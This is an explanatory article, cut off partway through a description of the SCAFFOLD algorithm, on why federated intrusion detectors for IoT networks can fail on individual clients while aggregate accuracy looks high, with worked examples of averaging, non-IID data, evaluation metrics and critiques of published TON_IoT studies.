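# Why federated intrusion detectors can fail on some IoT clients while the global model looks accurate

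## How a federated intrusion detector is trained and scored

An intrusion detector inspects network traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic looks like an attack. Long-established detectors such as Snort and Suricata compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns of known attacks. A learned detector instead uses a model trained on traffic labelled as normal or malicious to classify new traffic. Federated learning lets many devices or sites, called clients, train one such model together without sharing their traffic. The shared model can classify more than 99% of all traffic correctly and still miss most attacks on one device. How training combines the clients' work and how researchers compute the score both help explain this.

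### From network flows to alarms

Intrusion detectors usually analyze traffic by flow, which is the set of packets that two endpoints, such as a camera and its cloud server, exchange in one conversation. Software first converts each flow into a fixed set of numerical features. *Federated Learning in the Wild* (Doriguzzi-Corin, Cretti and colleagues, 2026) takes ten packets from each flow and records 32 features of each packet, such as its length and TCP flags. A small neural network uses this 10-by-32 table to estimate the probability that the flow belongs to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a victim with traffic. The detector raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds a decision threshold, commonly 0.5.

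A binary detector decides only whether traffic is an attack. A multiclass detector also names the attack type. It has one output per class and picks the class with the highest output. Operators want the name because they respond differently to a password-guessing attack than to a flood, but naming the attack is harder than detecting it, particularly in a federation. Datta and Imtiaz (2026), in *Class-Competence Aggregation*, trained both kinds of detector on CIC-DDoS2019, a public collection of DDoS traffic. Their federated binary detector reached a macro F1, a score that counts every class equally, of 99.56%. With five classes, the standard federated method reached 53.16%. Every client had both normal and attack traffic, so every client could learn the binary distinction, but some attack types appeared almost entirely at one client.

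Federated training avoids sending all the traffic to one data centre. Traffic records from a home or a hospital can expose what people do, and *Intrusion Detection based on Federated Learning* (Hernández-Ramos, Karopoulos and colleagues, 2023), a review of 104 works, gives privacy as the main reason for avoiding the transfer. Datta and Imtiaz add confidentiality between organisations and the bandwidth that raw flow records would use. Sending a model takes much less bandwidth. For example, the network of Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues has about 11,000 parameters and takes up 45 kilobytes.

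### One round of federated averaging

The standard training method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google with mobile phones in mind. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The server picks the clients that will take part, either all of them or a random fraction, and sends them the current global model.
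2. Each client trains that model on its own flows. It takes a small batch, computes how the error would change with each parameter, moves the parameters a little way in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next batch. It may pass through its data once or several times.
3. Each client sends its new parameters back to the server. The flows stay where they are.
4. The server averages the returned parameters into a new global model.

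The average in the last step gives more weight to clients with more data:

w_global = Σ (n_i / n) × w_i

Here w_i is the set of all client i's parameters after local training, n_i is the number of training samples that client holds, and n is the total number of samples across the participating clients. The server applies the formula to each parameter separately. If a parameter is 0.2 at a client with 900 samples and 0.6 at a client with 100, its new value is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24.

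The weights n_i / n follow from the goal that McMahan and colleagues set, which is to minimise the average error over all samples with every sample counting the same. Suppose each client took just one step, using all its data. Client i would return w − η g_i, where g_i is the gradient of its error and η the step size. The weighted average of these models is w − η Σ (n_i / n) g_i, which is exactly the step that centralised training on the pooled data would take. FedAvg saves communication by letting clients take many steps between averages, and this breaks the equality. After its first step, each client computes gradients at a different point. Clients with similar data stay close together anyway, but clients with different data drift apart, and the average of their models need not suit any of them. (FedProx and SCAFFOLD, two later variants, try to restrain this drift.)

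McMahan and colleagues tested the averaging of neural networks by training two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. When the models started from different random parameters, the averaged model performed poorly. When they started from the same parameters, it outperformed both original models, which is why a shared starting point in every round helps. But both sets of images were random draws from the same source, so this test reveals little about clients whose data differ. The paper reports elsewhere that FedAvg is robust to unequal client data, but attack traffic is a harder case than the abstract suggests.

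### How client data differ

Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client's flows are effectively a random draw from one common pool. Real client data are almost never IID. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) classifies departures from IID using P_i(x, y), the distribution of features x and labels y at client i. This distribution is the product of P_i(y), the mix of labels, and P_i(x | y), the distribution of features among flows with a given label. Either factor can vary from client to client.

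**Label skew** is variation in P_i(y) across clients. A camera with an open login port attracts password guessing, a thermostat behind a gateway may receive only an occasional scan, and most devices receive no attacks. *Federated Intrusion Detection System Based on Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2025) describes a federated version of the benchmark CIC-IDS2017 in which 203 of the 212 client datasets contain only normal traffic, so the federation can learn about attacks only from the other nine.

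**Quantity skew** means that clients hold very different amounts of data. A video camera generates flows all day, while a door sensor reports a few times. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) treats this as a minor problem for client selection, provided the server has a record of the amounts. Quantity skew is more serious when combined with label skew, because a client with little data may hold the only examples of a certain attack. In Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues' experiment, each of 15 clients has its own attack type, and the smallest client trains on 323 flows while the largest trains on 1,480,599. If all 15 took part in a round, the smallest client's FedAvg weight would be about 0.008%.

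**Feature shift** means that the same kind of traffic produces different feature values on different clients. A flood sent by a camera on a fast wired connection has a higher packet rate than the same flood sent by a sensor on a slow radio link. Preprocessing can add to the shift. Developers normally rescale each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, but Bouzinis, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues (2025) point out in *StatAvg* that clients who do this with their own statistics end up on different scales. For example, a flow of 500 packets per second becomes 1 at a camera with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 100, but 99 at a thermostat with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. Bouzinis and colleagues therefore have the clients send their means and variances to the server, which computes one scale for all of them.

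In binary detection, label skew takes the form of **differing prevalence**, meaning that attacks make up a larger share of the traffic at some clients than at others. *Majority Voting Versus Learned-Threshold Score Aggregation for Verifying IoT Security Events* (Ortiz-Garces, Molina-Granja and colleagues, 2026) reports attack shares from 12.7% to 22.4% across seven device types in the TON_IoT dataset, including a refrigerator, a garage door and a weather station. Prevalence matters because the probability that a flow is an attack depends on how common attacks are as well as on the flow itself. For example, a flow whose features are twenty times as frequent in attacks as in normal traffic has a 17% chance of being an attack at a client where attacks make up 1% of flows, and a 95% chance at a client where they make up half. Applied to these probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 lets the flow pass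 at the first client and stops it at the second. A shared model that cannot tell the two clients apart gives the flow the same score at both, so its calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and real frequencies, must be off at one or both of them.

Real federations probably mix all of these. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* reports that experiments usually divided one existing dataset among artificial clients by label, which produces label skew but none of the others.

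### The metrics

All the common scores are computed from four counts. True positives (TP) are attacks the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are attacks it misses. False positives (FP) are normal flows it flags, and true negatives (TN) are normal flows it does not flag.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all flows | Share of correct decisions |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of attacks flagged |
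| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | Mean of the share of attacks flagged and the share of normal flows passed |
| AUC | Area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate | Chance that a random attack scores higher than a random normal flow |

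Accuracy is the easiest of these metrics to misread. If 100 of 10,000 flows are attacks, a detector that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 99%, a recall of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing. The same detector's precision can also change with the share of flows that are attacks. For example, a detector that flags 95% of attacks and 1% of normal flows has a precision of 96% when a fifth of flows are attacks. When one flow in a thousand is an attack, its precision is below 9%, so more than nine in ten alarms are false.

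When there are several attack types, researchers compute F1 for each class and then average the scores. Macro F1 gives every class equal weight. Weighted F1 weights each class by its number of samples, so large classes count most. Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026) prove in *FLAM* that weighted recall equals accuracy, because the class sizes cancel, so reporting both adds no information. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues count the lack of a standard set of metrics among the field's open problems, and this lack makes results from different papers hard to compare.

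### Failures that an average over clients conceals

Suppose a federation has ten clients. Nine of them test the global model on 100,000 flows each, and it classifies 99.5% of those flows correctly. The tenth tests it on 5,000 flows, and it classifies 40% correctly. There are three natural ways to summarize these results.

- Pooled accuracy is the share of correct decisions over all 905,000 flows: (895,500 + 2,000) / 905,000 = 99.2%.
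- The client average gives each client one vote: (9 × 99.5% + 40%) / 10 = 93.6%.
- The worst-client score is 40%.

Pooled accuracy could hardly have revealed the problem, because it would still be 98.95% if the model had misclassified every flow from the tenth client. The client average does reflect the problem, but an average of 93.6% could also come from ten clients that all do tolerably well.

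If the training and test sets are divided among clients in the same proportions, pooled accuracy gives each client the same weight as FedAvg does. The tenth client then contributes 0.55% of both the averaged model and the score, so the client with the least influence on the detector is also the one whose failure lowers the score least. This way of scoring is common. *An Efficient Unsupervised Federated Learning Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2026), for instance, defines global accuracy as the mean of the client accuracies weighted by test-set size, which is the same as pooled accuracy.

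Averaging the clients' F1 scores can give a very different result from computing F1 on their pooled counts. Suppose two clients have 1,000 flows each. The first has 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.995. The second has two attacks and the detector misses both, for an F1 of 0. The average is about 0.50, whether or not it is weighted by size, but F1 computed from the pooled counts is 0.985. Stricker and colleagues measured such gaps with four clients on image and tabular data. The largest was 0.39, for weighted precision, in an image experiment where each client had one class that no other client had. They recommend that clients send their counts to the server, which adds them up and computes the metric once. This gives exactly the same figure as centralised evaluation, so a federated model can be compared fairly with a centralised baseline.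 However, the pooled figure does not show whether the detector works on each client, and in this example it obscures the detector's failure on the second.

Finding failures on individual clients requires reporting each client's results separately. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a critical review of how researchers test protections against malicious clients, lists reporting only global accuracy as one of the field's pitfalls and recommends per-client and per-class results. *Adaptive Meta-Aggregation Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Internet of Things* (2026) reports the worst client's F1 score and the 5th percentile across clients, because every device needs adequate protection. These numbers may be hard to get in a live system. Some federations use secure aggregation, a protocol that hides individual updates from the server, and *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization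 of Foundation Models* (2026) warns that it also hides local signals that might help an operator notice that a few clients are performing poorly.

A low score at one client does not by itself show that federated training is the cause. On a physical IoT testbed, *In-network Attack Detection with Federated Deep Learning in IoT Networks* (2026) found a best F1 of 0.896 for the federated model on one router and only 0.436 on another. But the centralised model reached only 0.587 on the second router, so some of that traffic was hard to classify even without federation, and only the remaining gap of 0.151 can be due to federated training.

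### Failures behind class averages and AUC

Averaging over classes can also hide a failure. The five-class test set of Datta and Imtiaz is 73.4% normal traffic and 2.1% LDAP, an attack that abuses directory servers to flood a victim. A detector that labels every LDAP flow as normal but makes no other mistake would have an accuracy of 97.9%, a weighted F1 of about 97% and a macro F1 of about 80%. Macro F1 drops the most, but a reader who sees only the 80% can't tell whether the detector misses one attack entirely or is mediocre at all five classes.

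Published results show that high accuracy can hide weak detection of some classes. *Federated Lightweight Transformer for Network-Layer Cyberattack Detection in O-RAN* (2026), which studies mobile radio networks, reports an accuracy of 94.89% and F1 scores above 98% for two kinds of flood, but weak detection of a third, rarer kind that uses ICMP, the protocol behind "ping". In *Sentinel* (2025), the accuracy of one personalised method barely changes, from 99.82% when the clients' data are alike to 99.78% under strong label skew, but its macro F1 falls from 99.68% to 76.69%.

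AUC can also hide a failure. It measures how well the scores rank attacks above normal flows across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one threshold. Suppose every attack on a client scores between 0.30 and 0.45 and every normal flow scores below 0.20. AUC is 1, but with the threshold at 0.5, the detector never raises an alarm. *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection* reports a milder case, in which a federated model had an AUC of 0.995 but caught 53% of anomalies at a threshold of 0.5.

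Some researchers instead report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%. This is closer to what an operator needs, but an operator has to choose the detection threshold in advance. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), which uses this measure for industrial control systems, notes that it sets the threshold afterwards from the labelled test data.

### Small and local test sets

Per-client and per-class scores are less reliable when they are based on few samples, as they are for rare attacks. A client that has a dozen samples of an attack and sets aside 15% to 25% of its data for testing has two or three to test on. With three, recall can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A detector that catches half of such attacks on average will catch all three in one test out of eight, and one that catches 37% will do so in one out of twenty. These odds assume that the samples are independent, but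 flows from a single attack burst tend to resemble one another. In the study by Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues, the largest client has 182,791 test flows and the smallest has 40. About half of those 40 are attacks, so each missed attack lowers the client's recall by roughly five points. The researchers average their results over ten training runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in training but does not add test flows.

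Datta and Imtiaz dropped three attack types with fewer than ten official test samples each because a per-class F1 would have been meaningless. This is statistically sound, but the final score then covers no attacks of those types. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) instead kept a class with five samples, computer worms, and found that no method could learn it. The same study shows that too few repeated runs can mislead. In a pilot with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run, there appeared to be a large and significant difference between two defences on one dataset, but it did not hold with six seeds.

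A local test set is also limited by its contents, because a client that draws test flows from its own records can only test for attacks it has already recorded. For the 203 clients with only normal traffic, recall is undefined (0 divided by 0) and accuracy measures only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm scores 100%. Software must either assign a value to an undefined score or leave it out of the average. Datta and Imtiaz set F1 to 0 for any class of which a client has no examples. Under that rule, a flawless detector would get a macro F1 of 40% at a client that has seen two of five classes. It would get 100% if the software left out the absent classes. Under strong label skew, this rule may account for part of a low average macro F1, so readers need to know which rule a paper used.

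Scores also depend on which part of a recording is used for testing. Most attacks in TON_IoT come near the end of each recording, and Ortiz-Garces and colleagues tested on the last part. Attacks made up 60.4% of their test events, compared with at most 22.4% of the full record for any device. When they reweighted their results to the natural attack rates, combining several detectors helped less.

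The alternative to local testing is one shared test set containing every attack type. *BRFID* (2026) uses both protocols for the same three-client federation and gets nearly the same accuracy, 99.92% on the local sets and 99.96% on the shared one. This agreement is unsurprising when every client scores above 99.8%. When clients have skewed data, the two protocols measure different things. A shared set can test whether the global model recognises an attack that a given client has never met, but not how well the model handles that client's own normal traffic or attack prevalence. Building a shared set also requires the kind of traffic that the clients joined a federation to avoid sharing.

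## Ten IoT devices split by network address

Most early experiments on federated intrusion detection gave every client the same mix of attacks or did not explain how they had divided the data. Mármol Campos, Fernández Saura and colleagues (2021) criticized this in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Things* after reviewing a dozen earlier studies. To better resemble a real network, they made each client one network address in the TON_IoT dataset, with the traffic recorded for that address. Belarbi, Mavromatis and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to neural networks in *Federated Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks*. Both groups concluded that skewed data harm federated detectors. However, the first study's scores for individual clients are probably mislabeled, and the second study reports only averages.

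### The ten clients and their entropy

Mármol Campos and colleagues used CIC-ToN-IoT, a version of the dataset with 83 features computed from the original packet recordings. They grouped the flows by destination address and kept the ten addresses with the most flows. These account for 4,404,084 flows, or 82% of the dataset.

The resulting clients, numbered 0 to 9, have strong label skew. Client 7 has only benign traffic. Clients 1 and 3 have 763,518 and 519,806 flows, and all but two flows at each are benign. Cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack that plants malicious code in web pages, is the largest class at the other seven clients, where it makes up 58% to 95% of the flows. Client 2 is the only one with denial-of-service, man-in-the-middle or backdoor traffic, and it has 618 such flows out of 740,117.

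The researchers measured each client's imbalance with normalised Shannon entropy:

Entropy = −Σ (c_i / n) log(c_i / n) / log k

Here c_i is the number of flows in class i, n is the client's total number of flows, and k is the number of classes, which is nine. The value is 0 if all flows belong to one class and 1 if all classes are the same size. Client 0 has an entropy of 0.52, with five classes that make up 58%, 17%, 17%, 5% and 2% of its flows. Client 9 has an entropy of 0.09, with 95% XSS and 5% benign traffic.

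Entropy measures class balance within one client, so it does not show how clients differ. A client with half benign traffic and half XSS has the same entropy as one with half benign traffic and half port scans, although neither has examples of the other's attack. Entropy also does not depend on which class dominates. An all-benign client and an all-XSS client both have an entropy of 0, but the only errors a detector could make are false alarms on the first and missed or misclassified attacks on the second.

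### Training alone and with Fed+

The detector was a multinomial logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each of the nine classes and turns the sums into probabilities. Mármol Campos and colleagues trained it for 300 rounds, with one pass through the local data per round, and held back 20% of the data for testing. They compared three arrangements: each client training alone, FedAvg, and a newer method called Fed+.

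Kundu, Wynter and colleagues developed Fed+ in *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (2020) because replacing every client's model with an average can make training collapse. In their federation of models for managing financial portfolios, the parameters jumped sharply after averaging, and training collapsed at the same moments. No client was malicious, and models trained alone did not collapse.

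Fed+ therefore lets every client keep its own model. At the start of a round a client continues from its own last parameters, not from the global ones. Each training step then pulls it slightly towards the centre. In the version that Mármol Campos (2024), in *Intrusion detection based on federated learning for Internet of Things scenarios*, describes, the step is:

w_k ← κ [w_k − η g_k] + (1 − κ) w_avg

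Here w_k is client k's model, g_k is the gradient of its error, η is the step size and w_avg is the average of all clients' models. Kundu and colleagues recommend a κ between 0.9 and 0.999. With κ = 0.99, each step moves the client's model 1% of the way to the average. Each client ends up with a personalised model, so the federated scores below come from these separate models, not from one shared detector.

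| Client | Largest class | Entropy | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with Fed+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XSS, 58% | 0.52 | 0.5526 | 1.0 |
| 1 | Benign, over 99.99% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7293 |
| 2 | XSS, 80% | 0.29 | 0.9435 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Benign, over 99.99% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9402 |
| 4 | XSS, 73% | 0.39 | 0.7283 | 0.9434 |
| 5 | XSS, 62% | 0.47 | 0.6525 | 0.9525 |
| 6 | XSS, 94% | 0.12 | 0.9412 | 0.9513 |
| 7 | Benign, 100% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5566 |
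| 8 | XSS, 95% | 0.09 | 0.9493 | 1.0 |
| 9 | XSS, 95% | 0.09 | 0.9508 | 0.6527 |

These effects appear large. Client 7 has never recorded an attack, and after it joins the federation, its detector misclassifies 44% of its benign flows. Client 9's score drops from 0.95 to 0.65, while client 0's rises from 0.55 to 1.0. Mármol Campos and colleagues attribute these changes to the number of classes each client has. They argue that a client with few classes easily learns its dominant one when it trains alone, but that in a federation the parameters of clients with more classes interfere.

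### A probable mix-up of client labels

Clients 8 and 9 don't fit this explanation. They have almost the same number of flows, 186,891 and 185,932, and almost the same mix of XSS and benign traffic. When each trains alone, their scores are within 0.002 of each other. With Fed+, one is perfect and the other gets a third of its flows wrong. The number of classes cannot explain that gap, though differences in their features could in principle.

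Sorting the two columns of accuracies suggests a simpler explanation:

| Alone | With Fed+ | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5526 (client 0) | 0.5566 (client 7) | 0.0040 |
| 0.6525 (client 5) | 0.6527 (client 9) | 0.0002 |
| 0.7283 (client 4) | 0.7293 (client 1) | 0.0010 |
| 0.9412 (client 6) | 0.9402 (client 3) | −0.0010 |
| 0.9435 (client 2) | 0.9434 (client 4) | −0.0001 |
| 0.9493 (client 8) | 0.9513 (client 6) | 0.0020 |
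| 0.9508 (client 9) | 0.9525 (client 5) | 0.0017 |
| 1.0 (clients 1, 3 and 7) | 1.0 (clients 0, 2 and 8) | 0 |

Apart from the labels, the columns are nearly identical, and the ten new scores match the ten old ones to within 0.004. Such a close match would be very unlikely if federated training had made detection much worse on some clients and much better on others.

The recall figures point the same way. Mármol Campos and colleagues report that clients 2 and 8 had an accuracy of 1.0 with Fed+ but a precision and recall of 0, which they put down to many true negatives and few true positives. But 95% of client 8's flows are attacks. A detector that missed them all could have an accuracy of at most 5% there, and at most 16% at client 2. The researchers say they used weighted averages over the classes, and weighted recall always equals accuracy, so on that definition the two scores could not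 differ at any client. They do make sense for a client with only benign test flows if the software counted attacks as the positive class. All its decisions could be correct while the software recorded its undefined precision and recall as 0. (The same two clients also have a reported false-positive rate of 1. That contradicts perfect accuracy too, and may be another filled-in value.)

The most likely explanation is that the client labels got mixed up between the two runs, perhaps because the clients joined in a different order. This is an inference from the numbers alone. The labels in the "alone" column are probably right, since the three benign clients have perfect scores there, as expected. In the Fed+ column, the three perfect scores would then belong to clients 1, 3 and 7, and the 0.5566 to client 0, whose five classes are the hardest to tell apart. A mix-up would also fit the design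 of Fed+, because a client that keeps its own model and trains only on benign traffic is unlikely to start raising alarms on 44% of it.

The scores above are from the 2021 preprint. Mármol Campos, Fernández Saura and colleagues (2022) published the study in *Computer Networks*. There seems to be no correction notice, but it is worth comparing the client scores with the journal's table before citing them. In the results section of the 2024 thesis, Mármol Campos compares only averages over clients.

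Those averages don't depend on the labels, so they hold even if the labels were mixed up. Mean accuracy was 0.8718 for clients training alone and 0.8725 with Fed+. If the labels are wrong, Fed+ changed no client's accuracy by more than about 0.004, so the table doesn't show client 7 collapsing or Fed+ rescuing client 0. It would then be evidence that federated training made almost no difference.

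The score of 0.87 is also only slightly better than the 0.858 average of a rule that ignores the traffic and always names the client's most common class. Client 0's own model did worse than this rule, with 0.553 against 0.585, and only client 2's model beat it by a wide margin. The same kind of model trained on the pooled data scored 0.724. Mármol Campos and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because a centralised model has to deal with every class, while most clients have only a few. Their point is reasonable, but it also means that much of the clients' apparent advantage comes from having an easier task.

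### The balanced and mixed partitions

Mármol Campos and colleagues then made the clients' data less skewed in two ways. In the balanced partition, each of the ten clients got the same mix of 43,549 flows: 10,000 each of benign traffic, XSS, injection attacks and password attacks; 3,500 scans; and 49 flows in total from the four rare types. The rare flows must all have come from client 2. Each client got only one backdoor flow, which it could use for training or testing but not both. This partition also requires devices to hold each other's traffic, which a federation is meant to avoid.

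In the mixed partition, every flow stayed with its own client. The researchers kept the four clients with an entropy above 0.2 (clients 0, 2, 4 and 5) and removed flows from their largest classes until each client's entropy was between 0.66 and 0.71. This left 393,819 flows, 9% of the original number.

| Partition | Mean accuracy alone | FedAvg | Fed+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By address, 10 clients | 0.8718 | Slow decline from 0.8725 | 0.8725 |
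| Balanced, 10 clients | 0.9065 | 0.87 | 0.9039 |
| Mixed, 4 clients | 0.877 | 0.8423 | 0.8869 |

Fed+ beat FedAvg in every partition, but it noticeably beat training alone only in the mixed partition, by one percentage point. That partition leaves out all three benign clients, so it can't be used to test the original problem of whether a federated detector would raise false alarms on them.

In the balanced partition, FedAvg ended more than three points below training alone, which is odd because averaging should do little harm when every client has the same class counts. The researchers suggest that the remaining imbalance between classes is to blame, but clients training alone had the same imbalance, so feature shift is a likelier cause. With Fed+, the ten clients' accuracies ranged from about 0.8 to 1. Each client had about 8,700 test flows, enough that random sampling would typically move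 its accuracy by only about 0.003, so the clients must have differed in something other than class counts. Perhaps the XSS flows given to one client did not resemble those given to another, in which case the partition equalised the labels without making the data IID.

### Neural networks on a more extreme partition

Belarbi and colleagues also took the ten destination addresses with the most traffic, but they started from the original TON_IoT flow records, and their clients look very different. They have 16.3 million flows in total, of which only 2.3% are normal, compared with 38% in the earlier study. Five of the ten clients illustrate the range:

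| Client | Flows | Largest class | Normal flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,786,885 | DDoS, 92.5% | 16,202 |
| 2 | 2,740,330 | DDoS, 36.2% | 149,315 |
| 6 | 1,165,842 | Scanning, 99.6% | 4,508 |
| 8 | 680,480 | Scanning, 99.995% | 22 |
| 10 | 425,249 | Backdoor, 99.5% | 0 |

Client 10 has all but 151 of the federation's 423,273 backdoor flows, yet its weight in FedAvg is only 2.6%. It also has no normal traffic, so a test on its local data could not reveal any false alarms.

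The researchers trained an ordinary deep neural network with three hidden layers and a deep belief network to recognise ten classes. The deep belief network first learns patterns in the traffic without labels, one layer at a time, and then labelled training adjusts the whole network. Training lasted 50 rounds, and in each round the clients made two passes through their local data. Besides FedAvg, the researchers tried FedProx, which penalises clients for moving far from the global model, and FedYogi, in which the server adapts the size of its updates to each parameter. Both did better than FedAvg, and FedProx was the more stable of the two.

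Centralised training reached an F1 of 94%, compared with 54% for the federated deep neural network and 42% for the federated deep belief network. Belarbi and colleagues attribute the drop to clients' parameters diverging during local training. The belief network's recall was 37%, which is also the share of DDoS in the ten clients' combined data. If the test data had the same proportions, a detector that labelled every flow as DDoS would have had the same recall.

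This is much clearer evidence of harm than the first study provides, but it does not show which clients were harmed. The scores are averages weighted by class size. Even the centralised model, with a recall of 93%, could be failing completely at one client, because missing every flow at client 10 would lower overall recall by only 2.6 points. Belarbi and colleagues break the results down by attack type in confusion matrices, which count how often the detector mistakes each class for each other one. The backdoor row is practically a result for client 10 alone. Scans and DDoS attacks are spread over many clients, however, so their rows don't show which devices the detector failed.

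### Pre-training on other devices' traffic

In the experiments above, the global model began with random parameters. Belarbi and colleagues also tried starting from a model already trained on traffic from the TON_IoT addresses outside the top ten. F1 rose from 54% to 62% for the deep neural network and from 42% to 72% for the deep belief network. The abstract describes the improvement as "over 20%", but the gains were 8 and 30 percentage points, so the benefit depended heavily on the type of neural network.

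A trained starting point would plausibly help by keeping the clients' models closer together. If a client has only scans, local training will make a randomly initialized model label everything a scan. A model that can already tell the classes apart makes few errors on that client's flows, so local training changes it less.

But pre-training also gave the detector extra labelled flows from the same testbed, which someone had to pool on a server. The experiment does not separate the benefit of a better starting point from that of the extra examples. Separating them would require knowing how well the pre-trained model scored before its first federated round. Belarbi and colleagues acknowledge that an operator may have no suitable public data and propose synthetic traffic as a possible substitute. Even with pre-training, the better network remained 22 points below the centralised model.

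### Normalising each client separately

Some of the remaining gap may come from preprocessing. To protect privacy, Belarbi and colleagues had each client normalise its features independently. They write in their conclusion that this can reduce performance, but they did not measure by how much.

The effect could be large on such skewed data. Client 8 has almost nothing but scans, so a typical scan there ends up near zero on every feature. A typical backdoor flow at client 10 also ends up near zero, and a typical DDoS flow at client 1 ends up fairly close to zero. The global model then has to learn three different labels for nearly the same input. The researchers also replaced categories such as the protocol with numbers. If each client numbered them separately during preprocessing, the same protocol could have had different codes at different clients.

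A centralised model with one scale for all the data avoids both problems. The 40-point gap between the centralised and federated deep neural networks may therefore be due to inconsistent inputs as well as model averaging. Retraining the federated networks with a common scale would show how much of the gap comes from the inconsistent inputs.

StatAvg, the method of Bouzinis and colleagues, computes such a scale from each client's mean μ_i and variance σ_i² for every feature:

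μ = Σ (n_i / n) μ_i

σ² = Σ (n_i / n) (σ_i² + μ_i²) − μ²

These are exactly the mean and variance of the pooled data. If the camera and the thermostat in the earlier example have equally many flows, their common mean is 202.5 packets per second and their common standard deviation is about 210. The flow of 500 packets per second is then standardized to 1.42 at both devices, instead of 1 at the camera and 99 at the thermostat.

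The scale is part of the global model, so devices that took no part in training can use it too. Bouzinis and colleagues report that their method achieves better accuracy and F1 than the methods they compared it with, on both network and host data. A public reproduction uses Flower, the same software framework that Belarbi and colleagues used, but it runs on memory records from TON_IoT's Linux machines and so does not test the split by network address.

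A common scale also has drawbacks. Belarbi and colleagues hesitated to share clients' statistics because the statistics can disclose sensitive information. A common scale can also hide changes in a quiet device's traffic when other devices are much busier. In the example, the thermostat's ordinary variation of 5 packets per second shrinks to 0.02 on the common scale, so a rise from 5 to 25 packets per second, which is large for a thermostat, would barely change the scaled value.

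## Seven training algorithms when each client sees one attack type

Belarbi and colleagues showed that a federated detector can do much worse than a centralised one on skewed data, but they did not show which clients it fails on. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues report a score for every client. They compared FedAvg with six methods designed for unequal data, using 13 clients in September 2025 and 15 in a November 2026 revision. The scores by client below are from the 13-client version, in which six of the seven methods, including FedAvg, produced a global model with an F1 of 0.00 on the smallest client.

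### A deliberate worst case

Each client is named after its one type of DDoS attack and has about as much benign traffic as attack traffic. Thirteen attacks come from CIC-DDoS2019. The revision adds LOIC and HOIC, floods made with two attack tools, from two related datasets. The amount of data roughly doubles from one client to the next. In the revision, the smallest client is WebDDoS, a short attack on a web server, with 323 training flows. The largest, HOIC, has about 4,600 times as many.

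Researchers call such a split pathological, and Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues chose it as a stress test. Most real networks would see several kinds of attack, including some that other networks also see. The clients represent networks in general, not just IoT devices, and their benign traffic imitates web browsing, email, file transfers and remote logins.

The detector is binary and about half of each client's flows are attacks, so clients differ in how their attacks look, not in how common attacks are. *FLAD* (Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2022) compares the 13 attacks using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For TCP flags, WebDDoS and Syn flood have an average distance of 0.98 from the other attacks, because they are the only two that use TCP, while the rest use UDP. No other attack has an average distance above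 0.25.

### Client drift and sample weights

Local training moves each client's model towards the parameters that suit that client best. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this client drift. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter w, and its error is w² at client A and 9(w − 1)² at client B. A does best at w = 0 and B at w = 1. The sum of the errors is lowest at 0.9, because B's error rises faster. If both clients train to their own optimum, they return 0 and 1 in every round, and the server averages these to 0.5. Smaller steps would bring the average closer to 0.9 but would take more rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that drift can slow FedAvg even when all clients take part in every round and compute each step on all their data.

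Weighting by sample count is a separate problem from drift. Suppose client A has 99% of the samples. The weighted error is then lowest at w = 0.083, and drift pulls the average further, to 0.01. Removing the drift would bring w back to 0.083, where B's error is still 7.6, compared with 0.09 at w = 0.9. A neural network has thousands of parameters, so one model could suit every client. If so, the main effect of a small weight is that the model learns the small client's attack slowly.

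In this benchmark, a client's size affects its influence on the global model in two ways. Each selected client makes one pass through its data per round in batches of 50 flows, so WebDDoS takes 7 training steps and HOIC takes nearly 30,000. HOIC's model can therefore drift much further from the global model, and FedAvg also gives it 4,600 times the weight of WebDDoS's. FedAvg's random choice of clients helps WebDDoS very little. Six of the 13 clients train in each round, and even if these were the six smallest, WebDDoS would have a weight of only 1.6%.

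### FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedALA

**FedProx** adds its penalty for leaving the global model w_t to the error that each client minimises:

local error + (λ/2) ‖w − w_t‖²

*Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) introduced the method and reports more stable convergence than with FedAvg. The penalty reduces drift but does not remove it. In the example with equally weighted clients, the average settles at 0.59 with λ = 1 and 0.79 with λ = 10, both short of 0.9. A larger λ also slows down each round.

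**SCAFFOLD** corrects the direction of every local step:

w_i ← w_i − η (g_i − c_i + c)

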